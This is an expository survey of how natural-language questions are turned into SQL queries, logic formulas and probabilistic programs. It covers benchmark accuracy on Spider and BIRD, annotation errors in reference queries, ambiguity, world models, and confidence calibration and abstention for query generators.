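LawZero proposes doing most of the computation in advance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier description of the Scientist AI, suggests training a neural network once so that it can answer each query quickly, which researchers call amortized inference. Statisticians already use this method, and *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) notes that training uses most of the resources and that inference on real data then takes very little time.

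Training does not remove this difficulty. If networks of moderate size could answer the official's question exactly on every database, they would be the fast method that hardly anyone expects to exist. So they must be wrong on some databases, and a single output doesn't show whether it is one of the wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor's accuracy depends on how much computation it can use, and describe its one-pass answers as fast but "potentially incoherent and brittle" on unfamiliar inputs. Averaging over the Explainer's proposals takes longer and should help, but the result can still be wrong if the Explainer misses an important possibility.

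Neural networks are safer when they guide a search whose results are easy to compare. *Learning to Condition* (2025) and *Learning to Guide Local Search for MPE Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2026) train them to help find the most probable complete state of a model given some evidence. The 2026 experiments used 25 difficult models with 351 to 6,400 variables, from areas such as medical diagnosis and genetics. A program can score any two proposed states and keep the better one, so a bad prediction from the network slows the search or leads to a less probable state, but does not affect the scores. Computing a probability instead requires summing over all the states that fit the query, and there is no comparably quick way to check a network's estimate of that sum.

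### What the proofs leave open about typical queries

A #P-hardness proof rules out a method that is fast on every database, unless complexity theorists are badly mistaken, but the official's own database may still be an easy one. If each batch went to only one clinic, the clinics would share no batches, and the original question would factor like the easy one. Facts that are certain also drop out of the calculation, so with thirty uncertain facts, a computer could go through all of the worlds, about a billion.

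In practice, weighted model counters do much better than the worst case suggests. Fichte and Hecher report that they handle larger problems each year, on test problems that come partly from real applications such as checking hardware and security protocols. However, a world model that links thousands of uncertain facts about medicine or politics might produce formulas with far less structure for a counter to exploit. *Worst-Case and Average-Case Hardness of Hypercycle and Database Problems* (2025) studies the average case for queries that count answers, but random databases may lack the regularities of the databases people keep (one supplier per clinic, one destination per batch), which often make a calculation short.

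## Benchmark tests of translation accuracy

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often a system translates a question into the right query, whereas hardness proofs concern the work that remains after translation. To build a benchmark for SQL, annotators collect databases, write questions about them, and write an SQL query for each question. This reference query counts as the correct translation. The system being tested receives the question and the schema, sometimes with a hint about the data, and writes its own query. A scoring program then runs both queries on the same database. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the results match.

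Comparing results is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, because two experts rarely write the same SQL for the same question. But a wrong query can return the right table. Suppose the official asks *Which open clinics received a contaminated batch?* and the database shows that contaminated batch 2 went to clinics A and B, which are both open. The reference query returns A and B. A query that leaves out the condition "open" also returns A and B, so it counts as correct. Wrong queries are even more likely to pass by chance on yes/no questions, which have only two possible results.

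The rule for comparing tables can hide further errors. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) notes that the official script for BIRD, one of the main benchmarks, compares the two results as sets of rows. This comparison ignores row order and duplicates, so if a question asks for all clinics ranked by number of deliveries, a query that ranks them in reverse order still passes.

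### Testing a query on many databases

Running the queries on more than one database can catch such errors. If a second database added a closed clinic D that received batch 2, the reference query would still return A and B, but the query with the missing condition would also return D. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, found a way to produce such databases automatically, before seeing any system's answers.

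Their method first makes small changes to the reference query, such as replacing ≥ with >, changing 34 to 33, or dropping a condition. This produces an average of 94 "neighbours" per question, most of which differ in meaning from the original. A program then generates random databases that fit the schema and mixes in values close to the constants in the query, so that some people in the table are aged 33, 34 and 35. The program keeps a database only if the reference query and a neighbour return different results on it, and no earlier database has distinguished that neighbour. The databases it keeps form the test suite.

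On a single database, 5% of the neighbours returned the same result as the reference query. With 1,000 random databases to draw on, the figure fell below 1%. Passing the suite doesn't prove that two queries are equivalent, so the score is an upper limit on true accuracy. Zhong and colleagues also compared their method with the official metric of the time, which checked queries clause by clause. They read 100 queries on which the two disagreed, and the test suite's result was correct for all of them.

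However, a test suite can only check agreement with the reference query. One reference query in their data selects cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000. In SQL the lower number must come first, so this query returns nothing on any database, and a system that wrote the numbers in the correct order would fail.

### Scores on Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

Zhong and colleagues worked on Spider, a benchmark from 2018. Its development set, which researchers use for their own tests, has 1,034 questions on 20 databases. The 21 systems that Zhong and colleagues examined ranged in accuracy from below 40% to above 70%. GPT-4o later reached 86.6%, according to *Spider 2.0*, XLANG Lab's website for Spider's successor.

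BIRD followed in 2023 with larger and messier data. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes its 12,751 pairs of questions and queries on 95 databases, which take up 33.4 gigabytes and often keep their original inconsistent formatting. Many questions come with a hint, for instance that a certain kind of loan requires the account type "OWNER". People seldom provide such hints when they query a database, and without them ChatGPT's 2023 score on the test set dropped from 39% to 27%.

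Spider 2.0 uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its queries can exceed 100 lines. GPT-4o solved only 10.1% of the original tasks, and o1-preview solved 17.1%.

Scores have since risen sharply. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), a system that generates many candidate queries and holds a tournament between them, led the BIRD leaderboard in September 2025 with 81.67%. Almost a year later, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported a top score of 82% on that leaderboard in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*. They write that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can score in the mid-80s, compared with 92.96% for human data engineers and database students. They also claim to have trained a model that exceeds human accuracy, but this is their own result. For Spider 2.0-Snow, a 547-question version of Spider 2.0, XLANG Lab lists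 scores of 90.31% for a system called Native mini and 13% for an earlier agent built on GPT-4o.

Systems that rely on a single model do somewhat worse. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* cites Google's figures for BIRD, which are 80.04% for its own Gemini-SQL2, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy can also vary widely with the difficulty of the question. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a smaller system, scored 68% on BIRD's hidden test set, with 77% on simple questions, 65% on moderate ones and 44% on challenging ones.

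BIRD keeps its test questions hidden and runs the submitted systems itself, but XLANG Lab has published the expected answers to all the Spider 2.0 questions for self-evaluation. Developers can therefore tune their systems to those answers, deliberately or not, which may partly explain why scores on Spider 2.0-Snow have climbed so much faster.

### Errors in the reference queries

All these scores depend on the reference queries being right. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the queries for 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development set, and for the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that had public reference queries.

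In the audit, an AI reviewer built on OpenAI's o3 first examined every example, ran queries on the database to check possible errors, and wrote a report. Two of the paper's authors then independently checked each flagged example, and all four authors discussed the cases on which the two disagreed. They confirmed errors in 228 of the 274 flagged examples in BIRD and 70 of the 79 in Spider. Finally, they searched the same databases for repetitions of these errors and added errors that a team at Arcwise had found in an earlier audit of BIRD. This brought the totals to 263 faulty examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%).

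They sorted the errors into four patterns, and one example can show several:

| What is wrong | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the wording of the question | 77 | 37 | Latitude and longitude are in the wrong order |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | 152 | 44 | A query about schools also counts school districts |
| The annotator got a fact about the subject wrong | 28 | 9 | Racing drivers who finished a lap behind count as not finishing |
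| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a "diagnosis" column, and either could be meant |

The true rates could be higher, because nobody systematically reread the examples that the AI reviewer had passed, and it missed 23 of the 161 errors on Arcwise's list. But the definition of an error is broad, and an ambiguous question counts as faulty even if the reference query follows a reasonable reading. In another paper, the same team (Jin, Choi and colleagues) reports 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow, so the exact figure probably depends on what the auditors count as an error. The audit used the August version of Spider 2.0, and the maintainers updated their reference queries in October 2025.

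One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12, and it comes with the hint "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12". The reference query joins the enrolment figures to the list of schools, keeps the state special schools (code 31), and returns the one with the highest K-12 enrolment. But the K in "K-12" stands for kindergarten, so the query also counts kindergarten pupils, whom the question excludes. If school X has 300 pupils in grades 1 through 12 and 10 in kindergarten, and school Y has 290 and 40, the correct answer is X, but the query returns Y because Y's K-12 total is 330 and X's is 310.

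The score then rewards the wrong behaviour, because a system that follows the hint writes the same query as the annotator and passes. If the database has no separate figure for grades 1 through 12, the right response is that it can't answer the question, but a system that said so would fail. If the same school comes first on both counts, nobody would notice the difference.

To find out how much such errors affect the rankings, Jin and Zhu took a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They changed 41 queries, 19 questions and 17 hints, and in six cases they altered the database so that a wrong query could no longer return the right result. They then tested all 16 open-source leaderboard systems that they could reproduce, using both the original and corrected samples.

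Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, while OpenSearch-SQL and GSR each fell nine, although GSR's score rose slightly. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set (1 means the same order), but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample.

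With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and many of the systems were close together, so some of the movement in rank reflects small differences. But the sample was the same before and after the corrections, and individual cases show how the corrections changed the scores. CHESS had been marked wrong on 12 questions where only the reference query needed correcting, and its query matched the corrected version in 11 of them. In five of the 12, the annotator had forgotten to make the query count each item only once. SFT CodeS-15B, the system that lost the most, had made the same mistake in two of these cases and originally received credit for it. The corrections also made some questions clearer, so better reference queries don't account for all of the improvement.

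These error rates make the current scores hard to interpret. If BIRD's hidden test set were as faulty as Mini-Dev, a system with a score of 82% would have to pass at least 35% of all questions despite faults in those examples. A system could pass a faulty example because the fault doesn't change the result on the one database used, because the hint leads the system to repeat the annotator's mistake, or because the system has learned the annotators' habits from BIRD's training set. The human score of 92.96% also measures agreement with the reference queries, so a person who answered the K-12 question correctly could be marked wrong.

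Google researchers Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. They examined cases where a query generator appeared to fail on Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, KaggleDBQA, and found that flawed benchmark labels caused over two-thirds of these apparent failures. The same errors affect tests of confidence scores that rely on these labels.

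### Formulas that fail to run and formulas that mislead

Errors in translation into first-order logic can be easier to detect, because a theorem prover rejects a formula with a missing bracket. Logic-LM, a 2023 system, sent the solver's error message back to the language model, which revised its formula. LINC, also from 2023, had the model translate each problem several times and took a majority vote over the prover's answers. On ProofWriter, a set of puzzles in simple, machine-generated English, GPT-4 with LINC scored 26 points higher than GPT-4 reasoning step by step in words. On FOLIO, which has human-written problems, the two methods did about equally well.

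An error message is no help with a formula that runs but means something else. A common slip is to use "if" where the sentence needs "and". For the official's original question, this gives

∃c (Open(c) → ∃b (Received(c, b) ∧ Contaminated(b)))

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a single closed clinic makes this formula true. With the uncertain records from the clinic example, the formula is false only if A and B are both open and both batches are clean, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.324. The engine would therefore return 0.676 instead of the correct 0.262. A majority vote would correct this error only if most of the model's translations did not contain it.

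Tests like these usually score the final verdict ("true", "false" or "uncertain"), so a mistranslation can pass by luck, just as a wrong SQL query can. A mistranslation can also turn a provable conclusion into an uncertain one. If the translator writes Received in one premise and Delivered in the next, the prover treats them as unrelated predicates and can't combine the premises.

A stricter test uses a theorem prover to check whether the system's formula and the reference formula imply each other. If both proofs succeed, the formulas agree in every possible world, which no test suite of databases can establish. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, from 2025, applied this test to small fine-tuned models and to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Models that did well on the usual measure, which counts how much of the reference structure a formula reproduces, often failed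 to produce an equivalent formula. Many of the failures involved variables that pointed to the wrong object or predicates with the wrong name. Both kinds of mistake change only a few symbols, so they lower an overlap score only slightly. The test still depends on the reference formula being correct.

### Questions with more than one correct query

A benchmark with one reference query per question can't represent a question that has several reasonable readings. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, built a benchmark from such questions. One is about each nation's total revenue in 1995. Revenue could be before or after discounts, and with or without returned items. The nation could be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year could refer to any of four dates, such as when the customer placed the order or received the goods. The question therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 readings, each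 with its own query.

The researchers used five databases from BIRD and one from Spider 2.0, and added nothing to make them more ambiguous. GPT-4.1 wrote 180 candidate questions for each database, and the researchers selected those that seemed realistic and ambiguous. They then marked every ambiguous phrase, listed its readings, and wrote a query for each combination of readings. This took about two and a half hours per question and produced 101 questions with 413 queries. They drew one or more intended readings for each question at random, which gave 311 tasks. Where a phrase needed a number, such as the threshold for a high amount, an annotator chose it.

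Annotating the questions was hard even for specialists. When the researchers first reviewed their annotations, they found errors in over 60% of the questions, including missed readings and phrases too vague to interpret precisely. A final check found errors in fewer than 2%. The same people carried out all three rounds, so a reading that never occurred to them would still be missing.

During a test, the system can question a simulated user, a language model that knows the intended reading and is supposed to reveal only what the system asks about. Hu and colleagues tested 23 models, including these:

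| Model | Finds every ambiguity | Finds exactly the right ones | Right result when told the reading | Right result overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59% | 0% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41% | 9% | 75% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 14% | 65% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 8% | 68% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17% | 2% | 52% | 26% |

GPT-6 Sol writes the best SQL when the user's meaning is clear, but GPT-5 does better overall because it detects more of the ambiguities. However, whenever GPT-5 found all the real ambiguities, it also reported at least one that the annotators had not accepted, so users would have to answer needless questions. Even with every ambiguity resolved, GPT-6 Sol got a quarter of the tasks wrong. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

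Earlier benchmarks of ambiguity were easier than ARCS. Ambrosia, for example, covers three kinds of ambiguity in small artificial databases. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini a description of the kinds of ambiguity to expect, its score on Ambrosia rose from 52% to 80%, but on ARCS only from 42% to 46%. BIRD-INTERACT, which also requires systems to handle execution errors and changing requests over several turns, is harder still. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17% in the other.

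ARCS draws most of its simulated user's intended readings at random, so an unlikely reading comes up about as often as the obvious one. Real users presumably favour some readings heavily, so a system that guessed the most natural one without asking could do better with them than it does on ARCS. Because the benchmark also leaves out unambiguous questions, we can't use its scores to estimate how often ambiguity causes errors in ordinary use.

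Annotators or language models wrote the questions in these tests, usually with the schema in front of them, and nobody needed the answers to make a decision. The tests therefore can't measure the intent gap. If the official wants to find patients at risk, a "yes" based on a clinic that returned its contaminated batch unopened would still count as correct.

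## Experiments with questions turned into probabilistic programs

An SQL benchmark supplies the database, so it tests only how well a system translates the question. A question about an uncertain outcome, such as who will win a match, also needs a world model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers. Researchers have written such models by hand, learned them from data, and asked language models to write them. The evidence that these approaches work comes mainly from demonstrations and comparisons with human judgement, neither of which measures how often the answers are true.

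### From a sentence to simulated tournaments

Wong and colleagues illustrate their 2023 framework with a story about a tug-of-war tournament. Josh beats Lio, then Alex, and then Lio and Alex as a team. The researchers wrote the world model in advance in Church, a probabilistic programming language. Each player in the model has a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the player is to slack off in a given match.

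Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code, then translates the story sentence by sentence. Its prompt contains the code of the world model, a few sample translations and the new sentence. "Josh faced off against Lio and won" becomes a condition that every simulated tournament must meet, and "Would Josh beat Gabe if they played again?" becomes a query. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

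```scheme
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(alex)))
(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))
(query (won-against '(josh) '(gabe)))
```

Codex handles varied wording well, mapping sentences to `won-against` even when they contain neither "won" nor "against". But it leaves out anything the world model cannot represent. For example, the phrase "even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex coordinated well, which the world model has no variable for.

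Church answers the query by simulation. It draws a random strength and laziness for each player, simulates the three matches, and discards the tournament if any result differs from the story. In each of the 1,000 tournaments it keeps, it then simulates a match between Josh and Gabe, a newcomer with no record. Gabe's estimated chance of winning is 23.90%, and Josh's is about 76%.

We can roughly check this figure by hand. If the stronger player always won, and we ignored the match against the pair, Gabe's chance would be 25%, because he would have to be the strongest of four players who are otherwise alike. Laziness moves the figure towards 50% because it makes results depend less on strength, while Josh's win over the pair lowers it. With 1,000 simulations, the margin of error is about ±2.6 points, so the decimals mean little.

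When the story adds that Gabe unexpectedly beat Josh, the program raises its estimate of Gabe's strength more if Josh is rarely lazy than if he often is. Codex has to turn verbal descriptions into numbers, so it translates "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. On the model's bell curve, 31% of players have a strength above 60, but only 16% are above 70. A reader can't tell from the final probability which cutoff Codex chose.

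Wong and colleagues chose the tug-of-war dialogue to illustrate their design, and they did not test it on participants or on a set of unseen questions. Earlier experiments found that hand-written tug-of-war models closely match people's predictions, but did not test translation by a language model.

### A new model for each problem

A hand-written world model can answer questions only about the variables it includes. If someone mentions that Kay has pulled a shoulder muscle, the tug-of-war program cannot use that information. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) therefore had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a new program for each problem.

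Llama first translates the statements and questions into code, using functions that do not exist yet, such as `pulled_muscle_in_match`. It then writes eight plain-English descriptions of the factors that might matter and how they depend on one another, scores them, and keeps the best. Finally, it writes a program that defines the missing functions. The system checks only that this program runs and returns an answer, and then simulates tournaments as Church does.

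The researchers compared the system's answers with human judgements about short sports stories. Each story reports the results of several matches and comes with eight questions. Three are about how strong certain athletes are, three are about how hard they tried (or, in the biathlon, how well they shot) in a particular match, and two are about who would win a new match. Participants answered each question by clicking five times on a scale, so they could show how uncertain they were.

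| Experiment | Information in the story | Sports | Stories | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains in detail how each factor affects results | Tug-of-war, canoe racing, biathlon | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | Names the factors without explaining them | Tug-of-war, canoe racing, biathlon | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | Names the factors and adds an unexpected detail | Tug-of-war, canoe racing | 9 | 20 |

Twenty other people supplied the unexpected details by writing comments that would change their own predictions, for instance that an athlete had just had an energy drink. The researchers kept nine of the 81 comments.

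In all three experiments, the generated programs generally matched people's average answers about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. Llama on its own usually matched people less well, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step before answering. The gap was widest in the third experiment, while for the biathlon the programs and Llama alone did about equally well. Llama alone tended to give too much weight to surprising results. After an athlete who usually won had one odd loss, it sometimes rated the usual loser as stronger.

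These results show a resemblance to human reasoning, which may itself be inaccurate. The athletes are fictional, so nobody can check their true strength, and a system that reproduced a common human mistake would score well. The evidence for the clearest advantage also comes from only nine stories and 20 judges. Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models both to answer such questions better on their own and to write better programs, so the gap between the two approaches could shrink or grow.

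### Confident answers from a faulty program

When a language model writes both the world model and the query, the engine computes the consequences of a mistaken program as precisely as those of a correct one. In the third experiment, one comment describes Quinn as new to canoe racing. According to the system's own description, a newcomer puts in less effort and is "probably less strong", but the code defines an inexperienced racer as someone whose effort and strength are both below fixed thresholds. If the simulation conditions on this definition, it discards every tournament in which Quinn is strong. The probability that he is strong then stays at 0 however many races he wins. The system does not catch this mistake because it checks only that the program runs.

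The programs also contain numbers that Llama made up. In one program, a pulled shoulder muscle multiplies an athlete's strength by 0.7. If both athletes try equally hard, an injured athlete who is normally 20% stronger than her opponent loses, because 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. With a multiplier of 0.9 she would win, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Nothing in the story supports either number, and more simulations would only estimate the consequences of the chosen number more precisely.

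Some errors do not affect the answers to the experiment's questions. In Llama's descriptions, a crew's speed was sometimes the average of its rowers' speeds, but the code did not compute an average. If the code added the speeds instead, this would never change the winner in the first two experiments, where every team had two members. But if three rowers with speeds of 50 each raced a single rower with a speed of 80, the crew of three would win using the sum but lose using the average.

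Generating several programs helps only if they make different mistakes. The researchers generated ten for each story and found them too similar, partly because Llama stuck closely to the examples in its prompt. Llama also had trouble representing the order of events, such as an injury in one match that affects later ones, until the researchers supplied functions for this. A method that averages over many generated programs, such as *Large Language Bayes* (2025), would show where the programs disagree but would not remove an error they all share.

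*Semantic Parsing to Probabilistic Programs for Situated Question Answering* (Krishnamurthy, Tafjord and Kembhavi, 2016) gives some idea of how much error comes from the world model and how much from the translation. It reports a benchmark test with about 5,000 questions on food webs, which are diagrams with arrows that show which organism eats which. The parser turned each question into a probabilistic program that treated whether one organism eats another as a random choice. A trained component set the probability of that choice from features of the diagram. The system answered 69.1% of the questions correctly. This rose to 75.1% with the correct logical forms supplied, 82.3% with the correct food webs, and 91.6% with both. Misreading the diagram therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as misreading the question. A test of translation alone would have missed this larger source of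 error, though the proportions could be quite different in other domains.

The system also answered some questions correctly despite these errors. A network given the questions and answer options but not the diagrams scored 60.3%, presumably because an answer such as "snake" is often right when the question is what eats mice. When the researchers spelled the organisms' names backwards, this network's score fell to 34.7%, while the full system still scored 57.7%.

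In *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*, Saparov and Mitchell (2021) treat the world model itself as uncertain. Their system assigns probabilities to theories, which are sets of logical statements, and looks for theories from which it can prove the sentences it has read. If a new sentence contradicts the current theory, the system can switch to another that fits. On the ProofWriter benchmark and a set of short passages they had written, it did better than the systems they compared it with. Every theory has to be consistent, but no algorithm can check that in general, so the program looks for particular conflicts, such as a set that provably has more members than its stated size.

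### Querying a model learned from a table

A model learned from data is easier to check, because its users can hold back some rows and see how well it predicts them. Huot, Ghavami and colleagues (2024), in *GenSQL*, extend SQL so that a query can combine a table with a probability model of its rows. Usually another program has learned the model from the table, though users can also write one by hand. The main additions to SQL are these:

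- `PROBABILITY OF e UNDER m` computes the probability of an event e according to the model m, or the probability density if e is an exact value of a continuous quantity.
- `m GIVEN e` conditions the model on e.
- `GENERATE UNDER m` creates artificial rows from the model.
- `t GENERATIVE JOIN m` adds an artificial row from the model to each row of the table t.

One of their examples looks for odd entries in the records of a COVID-19 trial. In shortened form, the query is:

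```sql
SELECT BMI, exercise, health_status
FROM trial
WHERE BMI > 20.3 AND BMI < 38.4
  AND (PROBABILITY OF BMI UNDER trial_model GIVEN *) < 0.01;
```

Body mass index (BMI) measures weight relative to height. The limits of 20.3 and 38.4 exclude the lowest and highest 5% of values in the US population, so no BMI returned is extreme on its own. `GIVEN *` conditions the model on everything else in the same row. The query returned eight participants with a BMI in the obese range who had reported exercising and having above-average health. This combination is unlikely under the model, but someone still has to check whether the entries are mistakes.

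Huot and colleagues prove that if the model can compute its probabilities exactly, GenSQL returns the answer the query's definition requires. If the model can only approximate them, the answers approach the correct ones with more computation, but only for queries that meet certain conditions. A cutoff can break this guarantee. For example, if a query selects participants whose figure is below 0.01, and the estimates for one participant approach a correct figure of exactly 0.01 from below, the query will wrongly include that participant however accurate the estimates become.

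Both guarantees are relative to the learned model. If the trial had attracted unusually fit volunteers, the model could underestimate how many obese people exercise, and GenSQL would compute probabilities from that underestimate with no sign of a problem.

In tests by its developers, GenSQL took an average of 0.41 seconds on ten queries, compared with 1.77 seconds for BayesDB, the most similar earlier system. The developers also compared the code that users would have to write. In one alternative to GenSQL, mismatched column labels make the program ignore a condition without warning, so the user gets an answer to a different question. These evaluations start from formal queries, not English questions, so they provide no evidence about translating English into queries.

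### From sports stories to a general world model

The sports experiments show that a language model can turn ordinary sentences into working conditions and queries, and can add plausible background knowledge, when there are few variables and the prompt contains similar examples. When Llama wrote a program about one sport, its prompt included finished programs about the other two. People also understand the rules of these games well enough to write a reference model and recognize an error in a generated one, but for a question about a new drug or a financial crisis, experts may disagree about which variables belong in the model. Forecasting real matches would show how accurate the programs' probabilities are, as long as the system did not already have the results.

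Conditioning on unlikely evidence takes a noticeable amount of computation even in these small domains. In the third experiment, the researchers halved the number of simulations per program to 500 because the new details made simulation too slow.

On-demand programs also lose some of the consistency that makes formal queries attractive. The eight questions about a story share one program, so its answers are consistent with one another. But if the user later asks a ninth question and the system writes a new program for it, that program may contain different assumptions. For example, stronger rowers might try harder in the first program, while strength and effort are independent in the second. An official who asked about contaminated batches on Monday and patients at risk on Tuesday could get two probabilities that cannot both be right under any single world model.

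## Tests of confidence, abstention and averaging over readings

A parser run several times on one question may write different queries, and these differences may signal an error. Suppose 35 of 50 attempts at the official's question use a column for contaminated batches and 15 use a column for recalled ones. The system could return the larger group's result with a confidence of 0.7, decline to answer, or combine the two results. Researchers have tested the first two options on SQL benchmarks. Work on combining results has mostly dealt with rival probabilistic programs.

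### Where a confidence score comes from

*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) compares three sources of confidence. The simplest is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. Another is to generate several queries with some added randomness, group those that return the same rows or mention the same tables and columns, and use each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that group.

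The third source is the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes the query. Different ways of combining these probabilities can give very different results. If a query has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.97 each, their average is 0.97 but their product is 0.40. Neither is the probability that the query is correct. The product is low partly because the model could have written the same query in other ways, so Entezari Maleki and colleagues combine the probabilities of equivalent spellings, such as `!=` and `<>`, and leave out formatting and optional keywords. This score did best in their tests on Spider and BIRD. Among the methods that need only the model's output, agreement between query results was the most reliable.

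Token probabilities can also be almost useless for detecting errors. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to pick the tables and columns that a question needs. Its token probabilities were close to 1 whether the choice was right or wrong.

### Correcting the scores

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, queries with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers sort queries into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more queries. *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) measured the calibration of popular models on four semantic parsing datasets and found that it varied with both the model and the dataset.

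Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, tried to correct the scores after the model had written its query. Their baseline was Platt scaling, which replaces a raw score s with

sigmoid(w₀ + w₁ · log(s / (1 − s))),

where sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). The two weights come from questions with known answers. With w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 0.5, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. In practice the correction keeps all queries in the same order of confidence, so it can't help to separate right queries from wrong ones.

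To do that, the researchers used the structure of SQL. They drew 20 more outputs from the model and counted how many contained each clause of the chosen query. In one example the query selected a shipment number where the question needed an invoice number, and only 15% of the outputs contained that clause. An extended form of Platt scaling then gave each clause's frequency its own weight. The first three number columns below show the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

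| Model and benchmark | Raw | Platt scaling | With clause frequencies | Ranks a correct query above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B, Spider | 16.3 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 72% → 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 41.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 71% → 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 17.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD | 23.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 67% → 72% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct query has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, before and after adding the clause frequencies. Random scores would give 50%. The corrected scores were therefore accurate on average but only moderately good at identifying wrong queries. On BIRD, Platt scaling alone gave most of the smaller Llama model's queries a confidence of about 0.3. That is well calibrated if about 30% of them are correct, but a user can't tell from it which ones to trust.

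### Declining to answer

A system can abstain when its confidence score falls below a threshold. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between two standard measures, coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Suppose a parser gets 26% of questions wrong. To lower its selective risk to 10%, it has to decline at least 18% of the questions, even if it declines only those it would have got wrong.

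In practice, abstaining when confidence is low also rejects many correct queries. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, added an abstention rule to several models and tested them on questions that differed from the training data. One model, T5-3B, wrote a correct query for 71% of questions about databases it had not seen in training. The rule caught 82% of its errors but rejected so many correct queries that only 27% of the questions still got a correct answer. The loss was much smaller on a set of hospital questions, some of which the database could not answer. The rule caught 92% of the errors in that set, and the share of correct answers fell only from 71% to 63%. Somov and Tutubalina found that such rules detect unanswerable questions more readily than wrong queries. The official may therefore get a low-confidence warning when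 the tables have no dates, but none when a query treats "any" as "every".

Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the risk has a provable limit. The developers take n questions for which they know whether the system's answer is right. They count a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. Let R(λ) be the average loss when the system answers only questions with a confidence of at least λ. For a risk limit α, they choose the lowest threshold λ for which

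n / (n + 1) · R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The last term on the left counts the next, unseen question as a wrong answer. With 254 questions and a limit of 10%, the system may give at most 24 wrong answers, because (24 + 1) / 255 is just under 0.10 and (25 + 1) / 255 is just over it.

If the next question comes from the same source as the 254 questions, the system has at most a 10% chance of answering it wrongly. The 10% limit is an average over all questions, including those the system declines to answer. A system that answers one question in five and gets half of its answers wrong therefore satisfies the guarantee, although its selective risk is 50%. The guarantee doesn't extend to questions about a new database, and it relies on the definition of "wrong" used to label the 254 questions.

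Chen and colleagues use conformal methods more narrowly, for schema linking, which is the choice of tables and columns. Token probabilities were uninformative, so they use the model's internal state to predict where its choice departs from the correct one. More than 90% of the faulty attempts departed at only one or two points. When the system detects such a point, it can abstain or ask the user, for instance, whether "race" means the race's name in one table or its number in another. With human help, it linked questions in BIRD to the schema almost perfectly.

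The guarantee applies only to schema linking, and a query can still be wrong when that step is perfect. When Chen and colleagues gave a small model exactly the right tables and columns, its measured accuracy on BIRD was 72.4%, compared with 64.5% when it had the whole schema.

### A 10% guarantee that carried 20% risk

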